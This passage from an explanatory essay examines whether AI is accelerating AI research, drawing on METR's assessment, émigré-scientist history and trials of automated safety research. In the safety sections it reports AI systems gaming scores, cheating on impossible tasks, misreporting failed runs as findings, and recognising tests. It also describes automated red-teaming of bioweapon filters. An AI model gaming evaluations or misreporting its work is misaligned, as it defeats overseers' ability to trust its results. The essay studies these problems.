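The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had staff inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, where they examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About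 Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

The estimate relies partly on an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but calls this judgement very uncertain. If progress became twice as fast, for example, this would mean that without AI it would have become 1.2 times as fast. METR also found that AI could not yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though some researchers saw early signs that this might change.

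If METR is right, total progress grew much more clearly at Anthropic than in American mathematics after the Soviet influx. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck, which holds that extra research labour achieves almost nothing unless compute also grows faster. Davidson thinks compute could still limit progress to several times its present pace. Even in the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labour could double output, so a doubling does not rule out a strict limit soon afterwards.

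Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. METR says Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that the hidden evidence strengthens the case. He also argues that public models alone could suggest a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old pace, but that including Anthropic's unreleased models shows the pace has increased.

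A faster pace could still have another cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's running thread on the forum LessWrong, compares Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were not good enough at the time to explain the change. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If reasoning training caused the first speedup, it may also have caused the second, with Anthropic benefiting later.

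METR's results are consistent with this explanation. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold, and it accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. But the two explanations could both be true, since AI might have helped Anthropic's researchers carry out reasoning training. Separating the two effects would require a company that adopted reasoning training without using AI in its research, and there may be no such company.

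Progress at OpenAI has accelerated even more on a narrower measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before the company trains it to carry out tasks. OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, tested on the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model's probability for the correct next piece of code used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent.

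*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger base models, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its training problems, applied the ideas its researchers had collected in the meantime, and then used newly available compute. The sudden change would reflect when the results of human research appeared, and AI need not have sped up that research.

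Loss also measures only part of a model's ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes a similar curve for Anthropic's models, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss does not depend on the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. General indices of ability show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers have suggested that this may be because models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer output, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

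### Human researchers at AI companies

Data on individual researchers would show more directly whether the incumbents gain. METR (2026) lists two estimates based on people's reports of their own productivity. Anthropic's description of its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a fourfold gain, and METR's own research gives a twofold gain. Anthropic and METR both urge a great deal of caution about these estimates. Anthropic also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code as before.

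Research output may have grown less than the eightfold increase in code. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. The Cobb-Douglas formula shows how this could work. If coding accounts for half of a researcher's work, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or 2.8. If coding accounts for a third, output doubles.

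Research might instead require code and other work in fixed proportions. A researcher who used to spend half the time on coding could then at most double the number of projects, even if coding took no time. The amount of code could also at most double, so an eightfold increase rules this case out only if the additional code is as useful as the old. In a discussion of Kwa's argument, one person described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree with his assumptions.

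Beginners may lose out even if the average researcher gains. In a small survey at Anthropic, four out of 18 people thought that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. If companies acted on this view, they would hire fewer beginners while experienced staff became more productive, and the losses would fall on the young, as they did in mathematics. But the survey did not measure how many people companies have actually hired.

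In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested how far AI can replace Epoch AI's own staff. They gave leading models tasks that Epoch regularly does, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results as they would an employee's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The work on every task would still have needed revision.

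The models did better at clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than at work that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but were worse at turning them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

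*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a later test of six models, including newer ones. None met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's general index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

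Incumbents gain from newcomers mainly through ideas they did not already have, so models that mostly recombine familiar ideas would bring smaller spillovers than the Soviet mathematicians did, even if the models did as much work. But Epoch's tasks come from one organisation's daily work and are a poor test of whether AI can discover something new. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence on that question.

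Epoch's experience also suggests how AI might go from helping employees to replacing them. An employee has to find and correct a model's mistakes until its work is usually good enough, after which the employee no longer needs to do the task. Epoch has reached that point with basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt, so Epoch removed the task from its test and partly automated it in its daily work.

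## Differences between émigré scientists and automated researchers

The historical studies measured what happened when people arrived or left. AI systems can do some of the same work, but they differ from émigré scientists in their numbers, needs, independence and knowledge. AI systems also keep improving, and a few companies control the best ones. These differences matter a lot for some of the historical findings and very little for others.

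### A much larger influx

The Soviet émigrés added between 1 and 3.4 percent to American mathematics, depending on whether one counts people, citations or papers. Automation could add far more. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. Growth from 5,000 to 200,000, for example, would be a fortyfold increase.

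Estimates from small influxes stop making sense when applied to much larger ones. Borjas and Doran's results on topic choice imply that each 1 percent increase in the number of mathematicians raised the share of papers outside their authors' original fields by 2.2 percentage points. At that rate, a 50 percent increase would raise the share by 110 points, which is impossible.

The same problem appears in actual data from Israel and Sweden. Borjas and Doran estimate that, across the ten largest mathematical communities, each extra percentage point of émigrés, weighted by citations, was associated with a mathematician with full overlap losing a further 0.38 papers a year. The influx was 2.7 percent in the United States, 10.3 percent in Israel and 16.6 percent in Sweden. At that rate, the most exposed Israelis would have lost about 2.9 papers a year more than their American counterparts, and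 the most exposed Swedes about 5.3 more. But the estimated loss was smaller in Israel than in the United States and about the same in Sweden. These estimates are uncertain, but not nearly enough to explain the gap. Losses may level off as an influx grows, or the two countries may have differed in other ways.

The historical cases may indicate the direction of AI's effect, but not its size. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates how fast AI research labour could grow. Each year, the compute available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold and the systems become about ten times cheaper to run, so the number of AI researchers that companies could run grows about 25-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. At these rates, AI effort doubles in less than three months and human effort in about 18 years.

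More effort speeds up research only if the researchers can divide the work. The economist Phil Trammell points out that standard growth models assume they always can. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, proposes a limit instead:

effective research effort = min(*R*, *P*)

Here *R* is the available research effort and *P* is the most effort that researchers can use at once with their current methods of dividing, coordinating and recombining work. If *P* is 1,000, raising *R* from 500 to 1,000 doubles the effective effort, but raising it to a million adds nothing more. Some steps also have to happen in sequence. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and then test each improvement.

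Trammell thinks that *P* rarely limited research in the past, because researchers were too scarce. If he is right, the émigré studies could not have revealed this limit. *P* can also grow, for example when companies develop better ways for AI agents to work in teams. If *P* grows as fast as *R*, the limit will never matter. If it grows more slowly, it could delay or prevent an explosion in AI progress. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring when additional agents mostly duplicate work.

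### Compute in place of professorships

An AI system needs no professorship, so the main explanation for the young mathematicians' losses, competition for vacancies, applies less well to automated researchers. Universities and companies could still decide that they need fewer beginners, but that would be a fall in demand for researchers.

Such a fall need not happen when AI does only part of a job. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) gives the example of radiologists. About ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that they would be practically extinct within five years, but their number has grown. One reason Narayanan gives is that people want more of a service when it becomes faster and cheaper. He also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineers' work, and that AI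 has not reduced the rest. These examples are weaker evidence about AI that could do nearly all of a researcher's job.

AI systems and experiments both need compute, so a shortage would limit what more AI researchers could achieve. It could also crowd out human researchers. If a company gave half of its experimental compute to AI-run projects, its human researchers could run only half as many experiments, even if they all kept their jobs. A company can buy more compute more easily than a mathematics department can create professorships, so this crowding out may not last as long.

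German universities rebuilt bombed laboratories sooner than they made up for the loss of dismissed scientists. Automated researchers would probably be easier to replace than the data centres they run in, because a company can copy a trained model far faster than it can build a data centre.

Competition for readers' attention, by contrast, becomes more important, because AI systems could write far more papers than the émigrés did.

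### Who sets the agenda

The émigrés chose their own problems, so most Americans working on the same topics competed with them. AI systems mostly work on what people ask them to, which makes them more like assistants or co-authors. This weakens the comparison with Soviet competitors and makes the studies of collaboration more relevant. Anyone with access can use an AI system, whereas an émigré could work with only a few people. However, the historical gains from collaboration depended on the quality of the partner.

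*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a post on LessWrong, describes two ways people and AI might combine their work. In the additive model, total research is the human contribution plus the AI contribution, or *H* + *A*. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI systems' work, and the total is *H* × *A*. If *H* is 10 and *A* is 1,000, a 10 percent improvement in how well people do their jobs raises the total by about 0.1 percent in the additive model and by 10 percent in the multiplicative one.

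The additive model treats people and AI as perfect substitutes, while the multiplicative model is a form of Cobb-Douglas production function. Incumbents would have the most to gain if the multiplicative model holds and the most to fear if the additive one does. A commenter on the post reports getting useful answers from language models only on questions they could almost answer already, because those are the answers they can easily check. This experience fits the multiplicative model and would favour experts over beginners. Another commenter doubts that human guidance will limit research for long.

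The role of AI systems may also change. *Building AI Research Fleets*, another LessWrong post, expects each researcher to direct many specialised AI agents. AI project leaders would pursue agreed goals on their own and ask people for guidance when needed. The more freely such systems chose their methods and problems, the more they would resemble émigrés with their own agendas. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers think a self-improvement loop is already starting, while others see today's systems as ordinary tools in work that people direct.

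### What the newcomers know

Soviet mathematicians knew things that Americans did not. Some of this knowledge was tacit, meaning that people had not written it down, and Ganguli explains that people pass on such knowledge mainly face to face. Companies train AI systems largely on existing text, so the systems should bring less tacit knowledge, and incumbents might gain less from them than from equally capable émigrés.

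But much of what the émigrés brought was already in print. Soviet scientists often published their best work in books, and Borjas and Doran cite research showing that very few of these books were translated into English. Asking the scientists directly was also hard, because around 1990 Moscow's international telephone exchange had only 16 lines to the United States. An AI system that reads Russian could have found many of these results without anyone emigrating. AI may therefore be a good substitute for émigrés where useful knowledge is written down but unread, as it probably still is in many small fields.

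AI systems also know something about nearly every field. A system with a working knowledge of neighbouring fields could replace a human collaborator, so human teams might shrink rather than grow as they did after the Soviet opening.

Copies of one system are likely to share its blind spots. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein together with Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. A standard statistical formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose *n* copies each estimate how promising a project is, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

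*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between copies' judgments is 0.2, a hundred copies are worth 4.8 independent judges and a million are worth 5. Trammell expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are far easier to alter than brains.

*AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes a narrowing of research, which may be partly because similar AI systems lead their users towards similar topics.

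Models often reuse known ideas, but they can also find new ones. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere near the surprising connections that people associate with great discoveries, apart from a few exceptions in narrow areas, such as some of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge found with Claude later that year, shows that AI can now contribute to much larger results, at least in mathematics. The difference in knowledge therefore weakens the case for large spillovers today, but it may not do so for long.

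### Arrivals that do not stop

The Soviet influx was a single wave, and mathematicians could escape some of the competition by changing topics. Even the émigrés, who were unusually versatile, had typically published in only five or six of 63 fields. AI systems can work in all 63 and may soon improve in the ones where they are weak.

This makes changing topics less attractive. In the earlier example, a mathematician left a crowded topic if the value of work on it fell by more than 3. If AI later lowered the value of work on the new topic by 2, moving would be worthwhile only if the old topic had lost more than 5. Mathematicians who left Soviet-style topics also went about a year longer without a paper, and AI systems can change a lot in a year. Beginners might still avoid topics where AI is strong, but they would have to guess which topics those will be when they finish their training.

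Organisations also need time to adjust, so Narayanan expects AI, like electricity, to take decades to have its full effect. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric power. It took 40 years to develop factories arranged around the assembly line, which made much better use of it. A study of the first decade would have missed most of the benefit, much as an early study of the émigré chemists would have missed the largest increases in patenting. But electric motors did not become several times more capable every year, so a research group that reorganised around one generation of AI might soon have to reorganise again.

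### Who controls the newcomers

An émigré could accept any job offer and later leave for a better one. With automated researchers, the AI company decides who may use them, at what price, and which problems its own copies work on. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that whoever controls the most capable AI might take power over everyone else, and they recommend keeping access to leading systems open to many parties within and across countries.

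Ownership also affects who gains financially. Borjas and Doran report that in standard models, immigration raises the income of a country's existing population by only about 0.2 to 0.3 percent if spillovers are unimportant. The immigrants receive most of the value of their work as pay. An AI system receives no pay, so its owner can keep whatever customers pay beyond the cost of running it.

Trammell notes that AI systems will presumably not leave a company to found a competitor, and that some growth models suggest this would greatly speed up technological development. A company may invest more in research if its researchers can't take the results elsewhere. But the émigré chemists' fields grew mainly because new inventors entered them, and some of the émigrés' collaborators went on to work independently. If companies keep the results of AI research secret, fewer outsiders can build on them.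 The chemistry finding therefore applies less to work inside AI companies. Ownership matters much less where the results are public and anyone can use the system, as with AlphaFold.

### Whether more research means more progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. In their model, more research effort brings diminishing returns because discoveries become harder as a field advances and because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. They calculate that such rapid progress would require research effort to grow about 600-fold in ten years, and they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year, which makes it about ten million times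 as large after a decade.

They have several answers to the objection that experiments would slow down all research. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine did not. Plentiful AI labour could design better experiments and extract more from old data, and companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories. AI systems could also have abilities that no person has, such as expertise in dozens of fields.

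These are good reasons to expect a large acceleration, but the allowance for experiments is a weak point. Equipment may set a limit on the speedup that additional research effort can't overcome. Under the formula used earlier for compute, a tenfold speedup is possible only if the elasticity of substitution is above about 0.77, assuming equal weights on labour and equipment and a fixed amount of equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast therefore requires either a fairly high elasticity or a rapid expansion of laboratories and compute.

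Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). They argue that science already produces far more papers without making faster progress. The number published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures suggest that progress stayed constant or slowed. In 1970, for instance, about 90 percent of the work that won Nobel Prizes was less than 20 years old, but by 2015 only about half was. They admit that all such measures have flaws; one widely used index of how much papers disrupt their fields does not count AlphaFold as disruptive.

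Both sides accept that each researcher now seems to achieve less progress, but they explain it differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse's model assumes that ideas have become harder to find, in which case enough AI labour could compensate. Narayanan and Kapoor think the number of papers is part of the problem. Scientists can read only so much, so they concentrate on work that is already famous and overlook unfamiliar ideas. If so, more papers would make matters worse, like adding lanes to a road that leads to a congested toll booth.

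The Soviet case cannot settle this, because the total number of papers hardly changed. AI systems might also relieve the congestion by reading the papers themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that science depends on human understanding. They give the example of the mathematician William Thurston, who proved many of the main results on foliations, a topic in geometry, in papers that others found hard to follow. Students stopped entering the field because they thought he would soon leave nothing to solve, although interesting questions remained. Thurston believed that neighbouring fields advanced more slowly as a result.

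A reader of the essay objected that it describes the language models of July 2025, whereas AI companies' leaders are predicting what much better systems will do. This is a fair criticism of the essay's points about errors and poor software, but it does not weaken the argument about understanding, which becomes more important as AI solves harder problems. However, people who mainly want a working drug or a more efficient algorithm may accept a result that few of them understand.

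### Whether historical cases are a good guide

Some writers on AI recommend learning from history, mostly the history of machines. *Building AI Research Fleets* points out that factories divided craftsmen's work into separate tasks instead of building mechanical craftsmen, and that trading firms similarly reorganised around algorithms. It calls for more case studies and for interviews with people who lived through such changes. A commenter objected that the word "fleets" assumes a particular way of using AI.

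Narayanan considers past technologies a sound guide to AI unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that improve themselves. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the earlier essay in which he and Kapoor set out this view, arguing that superintelligent AI could bring changes so large that treating it like earlier technologies is dangerous. Trammell's criticism is narrower and easier to test. He argues that data from a time when researchers were scarce cannot show what happens when they are plentiful.

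As precedents for AI, the émigré cases have an advantage over electricity and assembly lines because they show how scientists respond to capable newcomers. But even the effects of human newcomers varied. Ganguli's summary of earlier studies includes some that found gains for other researchers, some that found losses and some that found no significant effect. The conditions behind each result are therefore a better guide to AI than the average result.

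| Historical finding | How well it transfers to AI | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Americans on Soviet topics published less | Partly | AI needs no posts and mostly takes direction from people, but competes for compute and attention |
| Young mathematicians lost most | Uncertain | AI fills no vacancies, but employers may need fewer beginners |
| Mathematicians left the newcomers' topics | Partly | AI works in every field and keeps improving, so moving offers less protection |
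| Émigrés spread unfamiliar knowledge | Partly | AI can find unread publications but has less unwritten knowledge |
| Larger teams formed after the Soviet opening | Poorly | AI may take the place of partners from neighbouring fields |
| Researchers lost output without outstanding collaborators | Partly | Many people can work with AI, but copies share blind spots |
| New inventors entered the émigré chemists' fields | Well if results are public, poorly if secret | Outsiders need access to the systems and their results |
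| Outsiders avoided a star's field | Fairly well | People may expect AI to solve the main problems first |
| Lost scientists were harder to replace than lost buildings | Probably reverses | Companies can copy AI systems faster than they can build data centres |
| Numerical estimates of gains and losses | Hardly at all | They come from much smaller changes in research labour |

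## Whether automation would crowd out or speed up safety research

Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they don't. It needs many of the same inputs as capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable, and automation would give both fields more researchers. Safety research might grow and still fall behind capabilities research. Keeping pace probably matters more than growing, because more capable systems can do more harm when they misbehave.

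### An illustration with two fields

If safety research depends less on compute than capabilities research does, automating research labour could speed it up more. Suppose that each field's output is *K*^α × *L*^(1−α), the Cobb-Douglas formula without spillovers, where *K* is the field's compute and *L* its research labour, both equal to 1 today. For illustration, let α be 0.6 for capabilities research, which often requires training large models, and 0.3 for safety research. If labour grows tenfold in both fields and compute stays fixed, capabilities output rises to 10^0.4, or about 2.5 times today's level, and safety output to 10^0.7, or about 5 times.

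However, AI systems might add less useful labour to safety research, because its results are harder to check. If people could rely on only two ninths of the additional work, safety labour would effectively triple, and safety output would be 2.2 times today's. If safety research also lost half of its compute, output would be 1.75 times today's. The table also gives results for an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, at which extra labour makes up for much less of the missing compute.

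| Field and change in inputs | Output, elasticity 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Output, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, 10 times the labour | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Safety, 10 times the labour | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Safety, 3 times the labour | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Safety, 3 times the labour and half the compute | 1.75 | 1.2 |

Safety research grows in every row, but not always as fast as capabilities research. In the Cobb-Douglas case, safety labour has to grow 3.7-fold to keep up, or fivefold if safety research loses half of its compute. With an elasticity of 0.5, fixed compute limits capabilities research so much that a threefold increase in safety labour is enough if safety research keeps its compute.

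More compute would favour capabilities research. If compute in both fields grew 3.3-fold, about as much as the supply of AI chips grows in a year, capabilities output in the Cobb-Douglas case would reach 5.1 times its current level. Safety output, with three times the labour, would reach 3.1 times its current level.

Safety research would shrink outright only if it lost most of its compute. With three times the labour and a tenth of the compute, its output would be 8 percent above today's in the Cobb-Douglas case, but less than a third of today's with an elasticity of 0.5.

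### How well people can check safety research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith groups research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to raise a number, such as a model's score on a coding test. Most empirical science has no such number, but researchers can test a claim with further experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, people can only think and argue, and they often still disagree afterward.

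Carlsmith regards much of alignment research, the core of safety research, as ordinary empirical science, and expects people to evaluate it roughly as well as they evaluate physics or biology. He worries more about conceptual work, such as identifying new ways AI could go wrong or making an overall case that a system is safe. He therefore suggests automating empirical alignment research first. Large numbers of automated researchers could then test ways of checking the conceptual work, such as splitting a question into smaller ones or having AI systems debate it.

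*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that automation will favour capabilities research because its results are easier to score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, the best published model solved about 20 percent of the problems in 2024, and several models solved more than 85 percent by early 2026. Companies can train models directly on tasks with such clear answers, but honesty is much harder to define and score.

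A model may also behave well only because it recognises a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's findings about its model Claude Mythos. The model mentioned being tested in about 1 percent of transcripts, but measurements of its internal activity detected awareness of being tested in 29 percent.

Carlsmith had already answered part of this argument. Models also cheat on coding tasks, so companies have to solve many of the same evaluation problems to automate capabilities research, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so. Safety researchers could then use the solutions, but Carlsmith accepts that they might come too late, when capabilities are already advancing very fast.

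Lermen overstates the contrast, since some safety problems have usable benchmarks. But honesty is still harder to test than mathematical ability, because a dishonest model can act honestly during a test, while solving a hard mathematics problem requires actual skill.

Unnoticed errors could do more damage than slow progress. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems doing safety research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none of them meant to deceive. Systems trained to produce work that reviewers approve learn to avoid the errors reviewers catch, but may keep making the ones reviewers miss.

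Researchers can also draw a wrong conclusion from correct results. Suppose three tests each miss 10 percent of dangerous systems. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only 1 dangerous system in 1,000, but if they share a flaw, all three could miss as many as 1 in 10. Tests are more likely to share a flaw when copies of one AI system design them all.

Scientists usually correct such errors through further research. Physicists long believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that an AI company might discover its mistake only after deploying a dangerous system. The risk also grows if each generation of AI helps to assess the next. If each assessment has a 5 percent chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one such error over five generations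 is about 23 percent.

Human researchers make undetected errors too, and there is little direct evidence that AI systems' errors are harder to spot. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, but people detected that cheating. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch and expect this to change as the tasks get harder.

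The main disagreement is over how much difficult conceptual work the early stages of automation require. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build trustworthy AI alignment researchers mostly through empirical work. Bowkis and colleagues think that interpreting the experiments and combining their results into one assessment are already among the hardest tasks.

### What automated safety researchers have achieved

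AI systems have done well on safety problems that have a clear score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine AI agents to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. The problem resembles that of people supervising AI systems cleverer than themselves. The score was the share of a gap that a method closed:

score = (strong model's result − weak model's result) / (strong model's result when trained on correct answers − weak model's result)

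Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000. If the weak model got 60 percent of questions right and the strong model could reach 80 percent when trained on correct answers, those scores would mean about 65 percent and 79 percent.

The comparison favours the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. They also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had foreseen. For example, they worked out correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

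The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, but another method failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the more successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it badly.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran a broader trial covering ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed had about 30 minutes to train a small model on one chip. The agents tried to improve several benchmarks together, and a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero.

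For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of the simulated conversations that Chen and colleagues used as a separate check.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably involved some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest.

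Their test of human guidance is more informative. The agents started from a person's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. At least for problems with a clear score, this counts against the multiplicative model of research, in which better human direction makes all the AI work more productive.

Human direction may still help in other ways. Wen and colleagues found that nine agents made faster progress when each received a different general direction, because without one they soon converged on a few ideas. Chen and colleagues saw no such gain when they gave each of five agents a different human idea. Their agents ran on a newer model and shared a survey of earlier research, which may explain the difference.

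In both trials, people also chose the problems and decided how to measure success. Wen and colleagues now see designing good evaluations as the main bottleneck in alignment research, and evaluation design is much harder to score than the work they automated.

Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these were resubmissions of an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. An AI system did the detecting, so the true rate could be higher.

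Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a leading model. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 raised an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 percent. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise the early version's score on that same audit, so the result doesn't show that the two versions were nearly as safe as each other in other situations.

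Automation has also helped with safety work outside such trials. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for ways around the filters that block help with biological weapons. The company wanted the system to match or beat the combined findings of the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting such weaknesses. By its own assessment, it met this goal almost three months early.

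Together, these results make large growth in safety research plausible where success is easy to measure, but they don't show how much of the field that covers. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only when AI systems work for days at a time, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. In that case alignment might improve more slowly than capability, and the illustration's value of 0.3 for compute would be too low.

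### Compute and staff for safety research

So far, people seem to have been scarcer than compute in safety research. Wen and colleagues report having far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, and the methods in both trials ran on small models. Automation should help most in fields where researchers are scarcer than compute.

AI companies don't routinely publish how they divide compute and staff between safety and capabilities. The boundary is also blurred, because training a model to follow instructions serves both. OpenAI made the best-known promise in 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to an effort to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". It dissolved the responsible team less than a year later. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get compute.

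One company's broken-up team is weak evidence about the industry, but automation would give every company a reason to move compute. In the Cobb-Douglas illustration, a tenfold rise in capabilities labour makes each unit of compute 2.5 times as productive in capabilities research, while a threefold rise in safety labour makes it 2.2 times as productive in safety research. A company that was satisfied with how it divided compute before automation would then gain by moving some from safety to capabilities. If safety labour also grew tenfold, compute would become five times as productive in safety research, and the company would gain by moving some from capabilities to safety. Better methods for checking safety research could therefore lead companies to give it more compute as well as more labour.

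Carlsmith lists shortages of compute, money, staff and time among the most serious ways automated alignment research could fail. The only remedy he sees is for companies to make the investment. Even if companies had capable AI researchers, he would want capabilities research slowed so that alignment research has time to catch up.

### Which safety problems researchers choose

Some safety researchers have recently switched to research that should be useful sooner. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes such a change at Anthropic, in the team that studies what happens inside models. The team's main aim had been a complete account of how neural networks work. It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting plans that a model doesn't put into words.

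Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up its ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and turned to practical problems where it could measure progress.

The team made these changes for different reasons than the American mathematicians who left crowded topics, though the moves look similar. Lindsey doesn't mention competition from AI researchers. The team moved because Anthropic needed its help to investigate real incidents, and because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A full account of a model's mechanisms had also proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was working better. The team was responding to demand and to what had worked, much as American inventors did when they entered the émigré chemists' fields.

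Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own, has moved towards longer-term work, unlike some other safety groups. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives priority to understanding how such behaviour might arise in future models. Testing current models became the second priority, since those tests can't show what the next generation will do.

Automation could free people to work on vaguer and riskier problems by taking over the well-defined ones, as Wen and colleagues hope. But researchers under pressure to show results might instead choose problems that AI can already help with, as structural biologists seem to have done after AlphaFold. Work on safety problems with benchmarks could then grow quickly while researchers neglect misbehaviour that nobody can yet measure.

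### Whether displaced researchers join

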